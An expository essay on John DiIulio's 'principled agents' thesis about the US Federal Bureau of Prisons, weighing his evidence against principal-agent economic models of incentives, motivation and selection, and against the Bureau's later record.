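# DiIulio's principled agents and the choice between internalised values and incentives

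## The economic model of delegation and the puzzle of officials who work anyway

A "principled agent" is an official who serves a public agency's mission despite having little or no tangible incentive to do so. The American political scientist John DiIulio used the term in 1994 to address an old puzzle about why officials work hard. Most draw flat salaries, and their managers can rarely dismiss them and often cannot see what they are doing, yet many work hard anyway. James Q. Wilson, the political scientist who taught DiIulio, wrote in 1989 that "what is surprising is that bureaucrats work at all". Prendergast (2004), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, quotes the remark and applies it to teachers, nurses, police officers and social workers, whose conduct on the job typically has little or no effect on their pay.

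DiIulio came to the puzzle through his Harvard doctorate on prison management in several states, which he completed in 1986 under Wilson's supervision. He taught at Princeton until 1999 and then at the University of Pennsylvania, and in 2001 he was the first director of the White House Office of Faith-Based and Community Initiatives, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. His 1994 article on the US Federal Bureau of Prisons (the Bureau), "Principled Agents", appeared in the Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory. In it he attacked an explanation of organisations, popularised by economists, in which self-interested people do what somebody pays or watches them to do. Wilson had similar doubts. In The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies*, DiIulio recalls asking him why he used rational-choice theory to explain crime but rejected it for bureaucracy. Wilson answered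 that the theory accounts well for people who make a living from crime, but badly for the typical career official, who tries day after day to carry out the law faithfully.

In economic models of delegation, a principal is a person or body that delegates a task, and an agent is the person who carries it out. A prison warden, for example, is a principal, and a corrections officer is an agent. The two have different interests, and the agent knows things the principal does not. In particular, the agent can take hidden actions, meaning effort or conduct that the principal cannot observe directly. The warden may be unable to see, for instance, whether an officer walks the cell block every hour of the night shift as required. One remedy is incentive alignment, which ties rewards, penalties and monitoring to the wanted conduct. Another is to rely on internalised values, standards that an agent follows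 for their own sake, even when nobody is watching or paying. In a 2013 post for The American Interest that borrows DiIulio's title, Francis Fukuyama describes people with such values as in effect monitoring themselves. He gives doctors and professors as ordinary examples, since nobody pays them by the piece because nobody can measure the quality of what they produce.

How much internalised values matter depends on how far incentives can go without them, and on that economists have a fairly precise answer.

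### The standard model

The usual starting point is a model that Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1987. Holmström explains the reasoning in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016).

The model has one officer and one employer. The officer chooses a level of effort, e, which the employer cannot see. The employer sees only output, x = e + ε, where ε is noise from luck, other people's work and measurement error. The noise has mean zero and variance σ². The employer pays a fixed sum plus a share b of output. The officer's disutility from effort is c·e²/2, so each extra unit of effort is more unpleasant than the last, and a higher c makes the unpleasantness rise faster.

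One more unit of effort earns the officer b in pay and adds c·e in trouble, so the officer stops where the two are equal, at e = b/c. The fixed sum determines whether the officer takes the job, but not how hard the officer works afterwards.

If this were the whole story the employer would set b = 1. The officer would keep everything produced, pay a fee for the privilege, and work at e = 1/c, which is the ideal level, since there the value of another unit of effort just equals its cost. Risk spoils the arrangement. A share in a noisy output makes for noisy pay, and a risk-averse officer wants compensation for putting up with it. Under the model's assumptions about utility and noise, the compensation comes to r·b²·σ²/2, where r measures how much the officer dislikes risk. The employer ends up bearing that cost, because otherwise the officer works somewhere else. So the best b is the one that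 maximises what is left for the two of them together:

e − c·e²/2 − r·b²·σ²/2, with e = b/c.

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b = 1/(1 + r·c·σ²).

Galanti, Bookseller and Ray (2025), in *Scalable Principal-Agent Contract Design via Gradient-Based Optimization*, give the solution in this form and use it as a known answer to check numerical methods against. The share falls when the officer is more risk-averse, when output is noisier, and when effort responds less to pay (a high c).

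For example, if r = 1, c = 1 and σ² = 4, the best share is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and effort is 0.2 compared with an ideal of 1.

| Share of output, b | Effort | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat pay) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 (best share) | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.50 | −0.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 | −1.50 |
| Ideal: employer sees effort | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

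Even the best contract captures only a fifth of the surplus that would be available if the employer could see effort and pay for it directly. Under that contract, 0.08 of the 0.10 the officer needs in compensation is for bearing risk, and the rest is for effort. Stronger incentives produce more effort, but at b = 0.5 the surplus is already negative.

Holmström argues that paying a straight share of output avoids the gaming that a bonus for hitting a target encourages. A salesperson who has made this month's target will push the next sale into next month. An officer with a bonus for the tenth find of contraband would have similar reasons to hold back the eleventh. With a constant share, each additional unit earns the same reward regardless of earlier output.

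In the basic model, an agent on flat pay shows up but makes no effort, which is why the flat-pay row shows zero. That result is somewhat suspect because it assumes that all effort is unpleasant. Holmström himself writes that service is costly to the agent "at least beyond some base level", and that an agent who gets something out of the first stretch of work will do some of it without any incentive. Economists later built models on that concession, with agents who have a taste for the mission.

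### Why government makes incentives weaker still

The formula is poorly suited to prisons, partly because results there are a noisy measure of any one officer's effort. A quiet night on a cell block depends partly on the officer on duty, but also on the previous shift, the mix of inmates, the state of the building and luck. A supervisor who tries to infer the officer's effort from the result is mostly measuring those other factors. If the noise variance σ² rises from 4 to 99 in the example, the best share falls to 0.01, and effort falls correspondingly.

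Employers can sometimes use comparisons to filter out the effects of events beyond their employees' control. If every car maker has a bad year, a bad year at one of them is weak evidence of slack management. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, points out that many agencies have no rival to be compared with, although comparison may still work within an agency, for instance between tax collectors with similar tasks. A prison system's head office can compare wardens' figures, but the comparison is imperfect because a high-security penitentiary and a minimum-security camp hold different kinds of prisoners.

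A prison's performance is hard to measure. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Public Sector Personnel Economics*, list prisons among the agencies whose goals are inherently imprecise and have many dimensions, and whose daily tasks connect only loosely with the official mission. The obvious statistic is recidivism, the rate at which released inmates offend again, but that depends on years and places outside any officer's control. DiIulio worked on this problem in 1993, when he directed a study group on performance measures for the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, with Wilson as adviser. In his own paper for it, *Rethinking the Criminal Justice System*, he called for measures to replace or supplement the traditional ones of controlling crime and reducing recidivism.

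Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 why an employer might not pay a bonus even for work that is easy to count. Say an officer has two duties. One is searching cells, and a supervisor can count the searches. The other is keeping the block calm and treating inmates fairly, which leaves hardly any trace on paper. Time spent on one is unavailable for the other, so a bonus for searches leads the officer to search more and spend less time with inmates. If the duties compete one for one, the rewards for both must be equal at the margin, or the officer drops the worse-paid duty altogether. If the second duty is essential and cannot be measured, the employer does best to offer no bonus for either.

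Precise measures can do serious damage when they track the wrong thing. Wilson, in *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It*, describes American prisons that once paid the warden a sum for each prisoner and let him keep whatever he did not spend on food. This incentive was very strong and easy to audit, but it rewarded wardens for starving prisoners. Holmström's modern example is Atlanta's public schools. After test-based incentives came in, an investigation of a 2009 test found cheating at 44 of 56 schools.

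Even a warden who knew exactly which officers deserved more could do little to reward them, because rules limit managers' control over staff and money. Wilson explains that in a federal agency, Congress decides how many people managers may hire and at what pay. The Office of Personnel Management writes the rules for selecting and assigning staff, and the Merit Systems Protection Board sets the procedure for demoting or discharging them. Managers also cannot distribute savings as bonuses, since with few exceptions unspent money goes back to the Treasury at the end of the fiscal year. Cameron and colleagues attribute the limits on dismissing officials and tampering with their salaries to politicians' efforts to protect them from political meddling, and add that public-sector unions adamantly oppose pay for performance.

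Last, the model has only one principal, while government agencies answer to many. Fukuyama gives the example of a police department that has to reduce crime for the mayor while minority groups press it to avoid racial profiling and brutality. Prisons face similar conflicts. Legislators fund them and want them run cheaply, judges intervene over conditions, and the public wants punishment, safety and rehabilitation in proportions that nobody has agreed. Tirole sees this as a large part of the problem. A bonus scheme could in principle balance several goals, but somebody would have to set the weights, and the people with authority over the agency want different weights, which also change with elections.

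Under the theory, flat or nearly flat pay is often the right choice for work like a prison officer's. This makes the puzzle sharper, because the theory can explain why governments pay as they do, but it is harder to explain with it why anyone on such pay does the job well.

### What the model predicts for a prison agency

In economic models, officials can have reasons to work even without bonuses. Tirole names monitoring and career concerns, meaning the wish to look able to whoever decides on promotions and future jobs. In his simplest version, today's salary is fixed, tomorrow's equals what employers infer about the official's ability, and results depend on ability plus effort. The official then works until the marginal cost of effort equals δ, the weight put on next period's wage relative to this one's. An official who values both wages equally supplies the ideal amount of effort without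 a bonus, rather than zero.

But this mechanism needs conditions that are hard to meet in a cell block. The people who grant promotions must see the official's results, and those results must indicate how the official would do in later jobs. Tirole also shows how the mechanism can fail to start. If results reflect talent only when the official tries (for example, if they depend on ability *times* effort rather than ability plus effort), then the results from an office where nobody tries contain no information about talent. Superiors ignore them, so nobody has a reason to try.

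Monitoring is also patchy. Prendergast notes that supervisors of officials such as social workers seldom check cases at random and tend to review them when something signals an error. This gives officials reason to avoid mistakes that would trigger an inquiry, but little reason to do more.

The economic model predicts that prison officers will do just enough to keep their jobs. They will complete the head counts, key logs and incident reports that a supervisor can check, and skimp on things a supervisor can't check, such as patience with a difficult inmate at night. Tirole, following Wilson, illustrates this with correctional officers who put their energy into controlling inmates rather than into the mission of deterrence or rehabilitation. The model also predicts that wardens and ambitious deputies will work harder than officers who will not be promoted further, and that people will leave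 when an outside employer offers more. DiIulio claims instead, in Fukuyama's summary, that staff with strong bonds to one another and to a clear goal stay late and turn such offers down.

Some of what looks like devotion would fit the economic model. A deputy warden who wants to run his own prison has a career reason to work long hours. An orderly prison is also weak evidence of devotion, since order is the part of the job that superiors can most easily see. In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage*, a study of federal, state and local officials, Brehm and Gates report that officials work hard because of the nature of their jobs and the influence of colleagues and clients, and that supervisors' powers of coercion have little to do with it. That counts against a model based on monitoring and punishment, although influence from colleagues can itself be a form of monitoring. Stronger evidence against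 the model would come from staff with little left to gain, such as officers at the top of their pay grade and close to retirement, who take on demanding work for the agency that nobody ordered and that no superior is likely to notice.

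## What DiIulio found in the Federal Bureau of Prisons

DiIulio's 1994 article is subtitled "The Cultural Bases of Behavior in a Federal Government Bureaucracy", where culture means the shared norms, habits and loyalties that members of an organisation learn and enforce on one another. Fukuyama's summary of the argument in The American Interest is that many organisations perform well because of norms, values and social habits rather than economic incentives. People calculate what they stand to gain, but they also conform to their group's rules. An agency can use this by building a strong culture around clear goals, though this is hard for an agency that answers to as many authorities as a prison system does.

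Golden (2000), in *What Motivates Bureaucrats*, compares this dispute to an exchange in 1940 and 1941 between two scholars of government, Carl Friedrich and Herman Finer. Friedrich argued that professionalism and a sense of obligation to the public made career officials trustworthy, while Finer argued that only checks from above and outside would keep them accountable. Golden puts DiIulio with the writers who explain officials' behaviour by the norms of their agencies and professions. Her study of how senior career officials responded to the Reagan administration's political appointees found both self-interest and altruism, and found that self-interest more often led officials to cooperate with the appointees than to resist them. Obedience alone is therefore weak evidence of principle, and DiIulio needed to find conduct that self-interest would not explain.

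### The comparison with state prisons

DiIulio set out much of his evidence in two articles for the Federal Bureau of Prisons' magazine, the *Federal Prisons Journal*. In the earlier one, "Prisons That Work" (1990), he writes that by mid-1986 he had spent three years studying prison management in several states, mainly Texas, Michigan and California, and was not eager to continue. Then Norman Carlson, the Bureau's director from 1970 to 1987, read draft chapters of DiIulio's book and invited him to see how the federal system worked.

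DiIulio first went to Butner, a prison in North Carolina that the Bureau had opened in 1976 to test the ideas of Norval Morris of the University of Chicago. Morris wanted voluntary programmes, the least restrictive setting that security allowed, and staff who were "firm but fair". DiIulio saw clean units, excellent food and little idleness. A decade of studies there had found no effect on reoffending, but tentative evidence of less violence and lower staff turnover.

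DiIulio knew that Butner was a showplace, and he suspected that the Bureau simply had easier prisoners, more money and more officers than the states. He checked this in the archives. He also interviewed hundreds of staff and studied three high-security penitentiaries in detail: Lewisburg in Pennsylvania, Leavenworth in Kansas and Lompoc in California.

| Measure | Bureau | State systems |
|---|---|---|
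| Yearly cost per prisoner, 1987 | about $14,000 | about $21,000 in most |
| Inmates per correctional officer, 1988 | about 8 | about 6 in California and most others |
| Prisoners with a history of violence, 1987 | 45% | no figure given |
| Violent infractions at the same security level | "substantially lower" | no figure given |

Federal officers each covered about a third more inmates than state officers, and the federal system cost less. Cheap minimum-security camps do not account for the difference, since even the regular maximum-security penitentiaries spent under $13,000 per prisoner. Oddly, according to the same article, the Bureau's spending was historically near the national median. Either the states had become much more expensive by 1987 or the two statements are based on different ways of counting.

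The figures are weaker evidence on whether the Bureau had easier prisoners. Without a state figure for comparison, 45% could be high or low. DiIulio adds that states had sent the Bureau hundreds of inmates they found too hard to handle, but hundreds are a small part of a population that he expected to pass 100,000 after doubling. His claim about violence matters most, and he gives no rates for it. It helps that he compares prisoners at the same level of security, but two systems can define "maximum security" differently and hold different kinds of people there. Counts of infractions also depend on staff recording them. This probably makes the Bureau look worse, if DiIulio is right that its officers record more than officers elsewhere.

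### The uprisings of 1987

DiIulio's most vivid evidence comes from two prison riots in November 1987, a few months after J. Michael Quinlan succeeded Carlson as director. Nearly all the rioters were Cubans who had come to the United States in the Mariel boatlift of 1980. The immigration service had found thousands of the boatlift's arrivals unfit for admission because of mental illness or criminal records, and many had been in custody ever since. Others had been released but returned to custody after committing new crimes, and most of these went to the Atlanta penitentiary or to Oakdale, Louisiana. On the morning of 20 November, the State Department told the Justice Department that Cuba had revived an agreement to take deportees back, and the government announced the news four hours later. Detainees at Oakdale rioted on 21 November, and those in Atlanta on 23 November.

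The Oakdale uprising lasted eight days and the Atlanta uprising eleven. Across the two prisons, the detainees took 138 hostages and destroyed property worth $64.6 million, and the government spent another $48.9 million to end the uprisings and move the rioters. Quinlan refused to storm the buildings. He announced a policy of "endless patience" as long as nobody harmed the hostages, and he kept the FBI and other agencies at the scene under the Bureau's authority. All the hostages came out alive, and one inmate died in the first moments of the Atlanta uprising.

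During the hostage crisis, Bureau employees came from all over the country. Some reached inside their flak jackets for cash to give to the hostages' families. Middle-aged secretaries stood watch on the perimeter beside counsellors, officers and administrators, and union representatives put their disputes aside until the crisis ended. DiIulio interviewed hundreds of staff, and all but a few knew at least one hostage. A former hostage told him that the public was getting "loyalty to each other, selflessness in the line of duty" from people who mostly earned under $30,000 a year.

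The basic economic model, in which staff do just enough to keep their jobs, does not predict gifts of cash. Standing watch is more ambiguous, because managers may have ordered some of it and a national emergency, with the whole leadership watching, gave ambitious employees an unusually good chance to show commitment. Much of the conduct was also loyalty to colleagues, which can serve an agency's mission or damage it, since an officer who gives money to a hostage's family may also keep quiet about a friend who beats prisoners.

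For that reason, the staff's restraint afterwards is better evidence than the generosity. DiIulio reports that no member of staff took revenge on a single rioter. Loyalty to colleagues would have pushed staff towards revenge despite the Bureau's rules, and the chaos would have made a beating easy to hide. But DiIulio does not explain how he established that there was no revenge, and staff would have had good reason not to mention it to a visiting professor.

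### The discipline study

In *5270.7 Tells the Tale*, DiIulio (1994) looks at routine conduct instead of a crisis. The title refers to Program Statement 5270.7, the Bureau's policy on punishing inmates, which was about 45 single-spaced pages long. It required staff to be "completely impartial and consistent" and sorted offences into four grades of severity, from killing and rioting down to tattooing and faking illness. Much of it was vague. Disrupting the orderly running of the prison appeared in all four grades, and being untidy was a moderate offence.

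DiIulio followed the process through the three penitentiaries and found the same five steps in each:

1. Staff detect an offence. They estimated that they dropped or informally settled a quarter to a third of potential charges in the two lower grades.
2. An officer files a written report with a lieutenant, normally within 24 hours. Lieutenants dropped or informally settled 10 to 15% of these.
3. The warden appoints an investigator who had no part in the incident.
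4. A committee from the inmate's unit holds a hearing and can impose minor penalties. The best guesses were that these committees dropped or informally settled 5 to 10% of cases.
5. A specially trained hearing officer takes the gravest cases.

DiIulio found no similar incidents that the three prisons had handled in significantly different ways. Four employees who had worked in at least two of the prisons told him that the process was virtually identical in each.

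As a last check, which he calls loose, DiIulio put a hypothetical case to one supervisor and one ordinary employee at each prison. An inmate sets fire to his cell, several officers see him do it, and conclusive evidence shows the fire was part of an escape plan. All six placed the offence in the most serious category, and three gave the exact code, 103. All six described the procedure in much the same terms and named the correct range of penalties. Five thought the inmate would probably lose time earned for good behaviour and might face a transfer, and only one said the inmate would definitely lose his parole date. Their answers matched what had happened in real cases.

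This is good evidence that staff knew the policy, but weaker evidence that they applied it when nobody was checking. The sample was only six people, and the case was easy, with several witnesses and no doubt about the motive. A case on which officers might disagree, such as whether an inmate was untidy, would have been a better test of consistency. The outcomes of hearings and appeals are also hard to interpret. A 1987 study of six pilot prisons found that hearing officers returned "not guilty" in only 1.9% of cases, and in the mid-1980s the Bureau turned down between 85 and 95% of inmates' formal complaints and appeals at each level. DiIulio takes the low success rate of disciplinary appeals as a sign that the earlier steps were thorough, but the figures would be the same if the people deciding cases always believed staff.

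DiIulio was most surprised that line staff valued the disciplinary process, since officers in many state systems preferred to settle matters with their fists. His interviewees gave several reasons. A former legal counsel to the Bureau said that an officer who writes up a real offence knows that the inmate will almost certainly be punished, and "that's all it takes". A junior officer said that trainers warned recruits never to rough up an inmate, because they would lose their jobs and might go to jail. He admitted that he had sometimes wanted to do it, but said "the older officers here would never respect that".

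Only the wish for the older officers' respect is culture in DiIulio's sense. The threat of dismissal is an ordinary penalty, and the counsel's explanation is that paperwork got the officer what he wanted with less trouble. The two directors also emphasised different things. Carlson, who was not surprised by DiIulio's findings, pointed to "lots of training and oversight" and said staff knew the process worked. Quinlan called it a good policy and "one we really do believe in".

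### How the Bureau formed its staff

In the 1920s, before the Bureau existed, staff in federal prisons beat inmates for minor offences and served rotten food from slop buckets. Congress created the Bureau in 1930, and its first director, Sanford Bates, made sure the law gave him power to hire and fire wardens and other staff. He had seen California set up a prison department whose director could do little more than call a monthly meeting. Bates dismissed or demoted staff for brutality. Employees who publicly defied the policy of individual care for inmates soon had to look for other work during the Great Depression. The Bureau's humane culture depended on unusually strong incentives in its first decade.

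James Bennett, director from 1937 to 1964, added selective recruitment, a training programme and awards for managers. By Carlson's time every employee went through common training, and recruits from other prison systems had to pass careful screening and then retrain extensively. The Bureau often moved staff between prisons. Not everyone liked this, and it was not clearly worth the money, but it meant that staff and their families made their friends within the agency. Carlson encouraged these ties with meetings, seminars and award ceremonies. Some employees also had relatives who had worked for the Bureau. The warden of Lewisburg in 1990 had a father, two brothers and a son who had all done so.

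Carlson also divided each prison into units, each run by a team of security staff and counsellors. A unit manager was responsible for everything from cleanliness to release dates, which made it much easier to see who was at fault when a unit was dirty or violent. Carlson set up five regional offices, which DiIulio argues strengthened Washington's control, though some observers saw them as decentralisation.

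Carlson also redefined the Bureau's mission. In the mid-1970s he came to think that the emphasis on rehabilitation was crowding out security and public protection, so he made the Bureau's task running prisons that offered "safety, humanity, and opportunity". This probably helped the culture, because staff can see whether a cell block is safe and clean but almost never learn whether a released inmate has stayed out of trouble. It also made their work easier for others to inspect.

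The Bureau's directors served long enough for these methods to become established. According to a later issue of the Bureau's *Federal Prisons Journal*, five directors led it from 1930 until Kathleen Hawk took over in December 1992. By contrast, DiIulio reports that the heads of state systems changed every few years.

### How much of it was culture

DiIulio is open about Carlson's invitation and his own early doubts. Still, he gained access through the director whose work he later praised, and he published these articles in the Bureau's own magazine. His 1990 article says that a book on excellent public organisations would have to begin with the Bureau. He quotes staff at length on how fairly they treated inmates, but he quotes hardly any inmates. This doesn't make the findings false, but it does mean that staff who wanted to hide misconduct had a good chance of succeeding.

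A more basic difficulty is that the Bureau applied all its methods at once, so their effects are hard to separate. Internal audits covered both money and operations, and staff could be dismissed for breaking the rule against violence. Transfers created friendships, but they also let headquarters decide who got which post. Nobody compared federal prisons that had the audits but not the family feeling with ones where the reverse was true. The Bureau may also have attracted or kept unusually conscientious people, in which case its methods deserve less of the credit.

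DiIulio's examples of prison systems that copied the Bureau suggest that its procedures did some good without its culture. New York City introduced unit management in parts of its jails, and he reports less inmate violence, less use of force by staff and better morale. Maryland, which had a troubled prison system, adopted the Bureau's method of classifying prisoners and seemed to gain from it. Neither system had the Bureau's families, transfers or sixty years of history. In 1990 DiIulio credited the Bureau's success to how its leaders had led, organised and managed it, which covers audits and dismissals as much as shared values. *Well-Governed Prisons Are Possible* (DiIulio, 1998) again argues that good management matters, this time against sociologists who thought that inmates really ran prisons.

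From 1988 the Bureau surveyed its prison staff every year about such things as commitment to the organisation and teamwork, and the results can be used to check part of DiIulio's case. If the culture was as uniform as he believed, answers should vary a good deal between individuals but very little between prisons. However, the rules and training that all the prisons shared could also explain that pattern. And because the surveys covered only federal staff, they cannot show whether those staff were more committed than state officers.

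### The later record

In 1990, DiIulio forecast that the Bureau's prison population would roughly double within a decade. He thought the Bureau's conduct in 1987 showed that it could grow and still run safe and humane prisons.

In 2022 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations held a hearing on the Atlanta prison, one of the two where the uprisings had taken place. The subcommittee had spent ten months investigating corruption, misconduct and abuse there, and its chairman, Jon Ossoff, described long-term administrative failures that had probably contributed to loss of life. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal prisons chief deflects blame for failures, angering senators* (2022) lists severe staff shortages, poor health care and barely edible food among the Bureau's wider problems.

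Allegations about Thomson, a federal penitentiary in Illinois, bear more directly on culture. The Marshall Project (2023), a non-profit newsroom that covers criminal justice, reports that some of the staff's practices shocked a new warden and his deputy, who arrived in the spring of 2022. A former prisoner said that officers thought the warden was too soft and wanted him gone so they could keep beating inmates. The deputy had worked in the federal system for thirty years, and the warden had come from a federal prison in New Jersey. If practices at Thomson could shock people from elsewhere in the federal system, the Bureau no longer had the uniformity that DiIulio had found at Lewisburg, Leavenworth and Lompoc.

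The methods that once spread good habits through the Bureau can also spread bad ones. An internal investigation found that staff at the Florence prison complex in Colorado had used excessive force, and that the warden should have stopped it but did not. He had run Thomson for a year before moving to Florence. The Marshall Project (2024) reported that by October 2024 the Bureau had put him in charge of a national training academy.

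The Bureau responded to its problems partly with more monitoring. In written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2023), its director said that the internal affairs office had grown from 29 investigators to 146. Of these, 64 had previously reported to the wardens of the prisons where they served and now reported only to that office. The staff's knowledge of the rules also seems to have declined. DiIulio's six employees could recite the discipline policy in more detail than he wanted to hear. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Strategic Approach Needed to Prevent and Address Employee Misconduct* (2025) that the Bureau had not fully communicated its rules on misconduct by its own employees.

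The culture may have decayed, or DiIulio may have missed abuse that was already there. He did not study Atlanta in the same detail as his three penitentiaries, and abuse in one prison does not show what happens in the rest. The shock of the two managers at Thomson fits decay somewhat better, since both had presumably learned the job in a Bureau where such things were not normal.

If this was decay, it took at most the 35 years between the uprisings and the Senate hearing, roughly one working life. Over that time a culture has to pass to officers who never met its founders, and the Bureau has struggled to recruit and keep officers. The Congressional Research Service's *Correctional Officer Staffing in Federal Prisons* (2026) calls the staffing problems acute and notes that the Bureau has offered officers incentives to join and to stay. New officers also learn from those already on the cell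 block. The junior officer whom DiIulio interviewed kept his hands off inmates partly because older officers would have thought less of him otherwise. In a prison where older officers beat inmates, the same wish for their respect would push a recruit to join in.

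## Whether economic models can explain principled agents

The main reply to DiIulio is that an economist can accept nearly everything he reported about the Bureau and still keep the principal-agent model. The economist only has to add one term for what an officer gets out of doing the job well, such as pride in a calm cell block or the respect of older colleagues.

### Letting the agent care about the mission

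Let v be the value the officer places on each unit of effort for the mission. The officer's payoff from working is then b·e + v·e − c·e²/2, and the same reasoning as in the basic model gives

e = (b + v)/c.

On flat pay, b is zero. With v = 0.8 and c = 1, effort is 0.8, whereas the basic model predicted none. Output minus the cost of effort is 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.48, not counting the officer's satisfaction, compared with 0.10 under the best bonus contract in the earlier example. Flat pay carries no risk, so a motivated officer on a salary comes close to the 0.50 available to an employer who can see effort directly.

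Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, model how an agent's commitment to a mission affects bonuses. In their model a project succeeds or fails, effort sets the chance of success, and the employer must pay at least a minimum wage either way. If the agent has poor outside options and values success less than the employer does, the best bonus is half the difference between the two values. If success is worth 0.5 to the employer, an agent who doesn't care about the mission gets a bonus of 0.25 and supplies effort of 0.25. An agent who values success at 0.3 gets a bonus of 0.1 and supplies effort of 0.4. Weak incentives and hard work can therefore go together, which is roughly what DiIulio saw.

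Economists can choose v to fit almost any conduct. They can say that an officer who gives cash to a hostage's family has a high v, that one who shirks has a low v, and that one who beats inmates must value something else. But if they infer v from the conduct they want to explain, they have only described that conduct in new notation. Besley and Ghatak state that they take the level of motivation as given. Their model still makes a testable prediction. An agent's motivation depends on a particular mission, so it should fall if a new principal changes that mission. But the model does not explain why federal officers would have a higher v than state officers, which is what DiIulio wanted to know.

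In 1998 the political scientists Richard Waterman and Kenneth Meier proposed dropping the assumption that principals and agents always want different things. They let the degree of conflict vary, along with how much each side knows, which gives eight combinations. The standard model, with conflicting goals and a better-informed agent, is only one of them. If an officer already wants what the warden wants, the officer's private knowledge is much less of a threat. Researchers can then measure agreement separately from effort, which helps with the problem of fitting v after the fact. The proposal doesn't explain how an agency comes to have officials who agree with it.

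### Who stays and who leaves

Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, answer that question with a model of government careers in which some officials, the zealots, care about policy and others, the slackers, care only about material rewards. The legislature cannot tell them apart. Each official decides whether to make the effort to become an expert in the agency's work, and later whether to stay or leave for a job that pays more. Much of the expertise, such as mastery of the agency's own records system, is worth far less outside the agency.

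Slackers never become experts, because government gives them no reward for the effort, and they leave for better pay. Zealots may become experts and stay if the legislature gives experts discretion (freedom to choose policy within some range). A zealot who could earn $10,000 more elsewhere stays if making the decisions, rather than leaving them to a successor, is worth more to them than the extra money. Discretion is "a substitute for money, but only for zealots". Job security helps because officials benefit from their expertise only if they are still there to use it. Rules against dismissal mainly protect idle staff in the basic model, but in this one they help an agency keep its committed staff.

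The legislature would ideally like expert slackers, who would carry out its policy without an agenda of their own, but no equilibrium of the model produces them. The legislature gets either zealots, who are experts with strong views, or officials with no expertise. It gets no experts if jobs are insecure, if government pay is too far below outside pay, or if it disagrees with the zealots so much that it refuses to give them discretion.

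This fits the Bureau's wardens and directors better than its junior officers. Carlson could redefine the agency's mission, while an officer on a cell block had to follow a detailed discipline policy. The model also implies that when zealots are common, each has less reason to stay, because one who leaves can expect another to do the work. This conflicts with DiIulio's account, in which committed colleagues made the Bureau's staff more committed. Brehm and Gates's finding that fellow employees influence how hard officials work supports DiIulio on this point.

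### Useful bias and unwanted recruits

In *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, Prendergast shows that whether more motivation means better service to the principal depends on what the official cares about. In his model, an official decides whether a client should get something, and more effort makes the decision more accurate. An official who sympathises with clients will work harder only if accuracy is good for the clients. Heart patients want surgery only if they need it, so a sympathetic doctor makes a careful diagnosis. Tax cheats are better off with a careless investigator, so the tax office does better with staff who are hostile to them.

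Complaints can change which officials are best. Suppose a welfare applicant gains 1 when the office correctly approves a claim instead of wrongly refusing it, and loses 0.8 when it correctly refuses a claim instead of wrongly approving it. If supervisors correct 10% of both kinds of mistake, accuracy is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.18 to applicants, and a sympathetic official works harder than a hostile one. But applicants complain only about wrongful refusals. If their complaints lead supervisors to correct 50% of these, the value of accuracy to applicants falls to 0.5 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.22. Applicants then lose from careful work, so the hostile official works harder.

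Prison discipline resembles the tax case, since guilty inmates want an acquittal at least as much as innocent ones do. By this reasoning, an investigator who is suspicious of inmates may be more thorough. However, the model assumes that the principal can always make officials reveal what they have found. It therefore does not cover officers who invent charges, who are a large part of the danger in a prison.

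An agency that cannot see applicants' preferences may also attract the wrong people. Prendergast finds that if preferences vary enough, the applicants are the people the principal most wants and those it least wants. Both groups care intensely about what happens to clients, and the second will accept lower pay for the chance to act on views the principal rejects. People in between care less and take other jobs. A prison might therefore attract people who want to treat inmates decently and people who want to hurt them, while putting off everyone else.

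Higher pay does not solve this. It gives current staff more reason to protect their jobs, but it also attracts people who come for the money, so average motivation can fall. Gailmard and Patty likewise find that pay above the outside wage keeps slackers as well as zealots. Both results make careful screening more important. Neither shows that prisons should pay badly, since low pay also drives out committed staff.

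### What makes officials work

Brehm and Gates tested explanations of this kind with surveys, observational studies, administrative records and computer simulations. Prendergast quotes their conclusion that officials' "own preferences have the greatest effect on behavior", although Brehm and Gates did not find money irrelevant. Social workers ranked clients as the most important influence on how they spent their time, and the reason they gave most often for liking the job was helping others. Those who held these views were more likely to do unpleasant tasks such as taking paperwork home.

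The paperwork is better evidence than the rankings, because people like to say that they work for others. The finding that supervisors' coercive powers explain little is also somewhat ambiguous. If the threat of dismissal works on everyone, supervisors rarely have to carry it out, and a study that compares officials will find little effect. Fear of dismissal could have restrained DiIulio's junior officer even if no supervisor acted on the threat.

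In *Bureaucratic Politics Arising from, Not Defined by, a Principal-Agency Dyad* (2015), Brehm and Gates argue for studying individual officials because treating an agency as a single agent hides its internal conflicts. This is a fair criticism of the debate about the Bureau, since an average v of 0.8 could describe a prison where all the officers are fairly committed or one where most are devoted and a few are brutal.

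### Selection or socialisation

Even if officials' own preferences drive their work, they may have formed those preferences before or after joining. An agency can recruit and keep people who already have the right values (selection) or instil those values in people after they join (socialisation). DiIulio's account relies heavily on socialisation through the Bureau's training and transfers, but he had no measurements of recruits' values from before they joined.

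Zachary Oberfield's *Becoming Bureaucrats* (2014) concludes that what officials become depends strongly on self-selection and recruitment. Oberfield followed new police officers and welfare caseworkers in the United States over their first two years, checking their motivations, attitudes and sense of identity at five points, according to a review in Allegra Laboratory. In a longer study, Oberfield surveyed an entering group of police officers over ten years and found little evidence that the department had radically changed them. Police training is unusually intense, so if socialisation were very powerful, its effects should have appeared there.

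The ten-year study also counts against theories in which people who fit poorly leave, because officers' fit with the department was not a key determinant of who quit. That leaves recruitment as the main influence, at least in that department.

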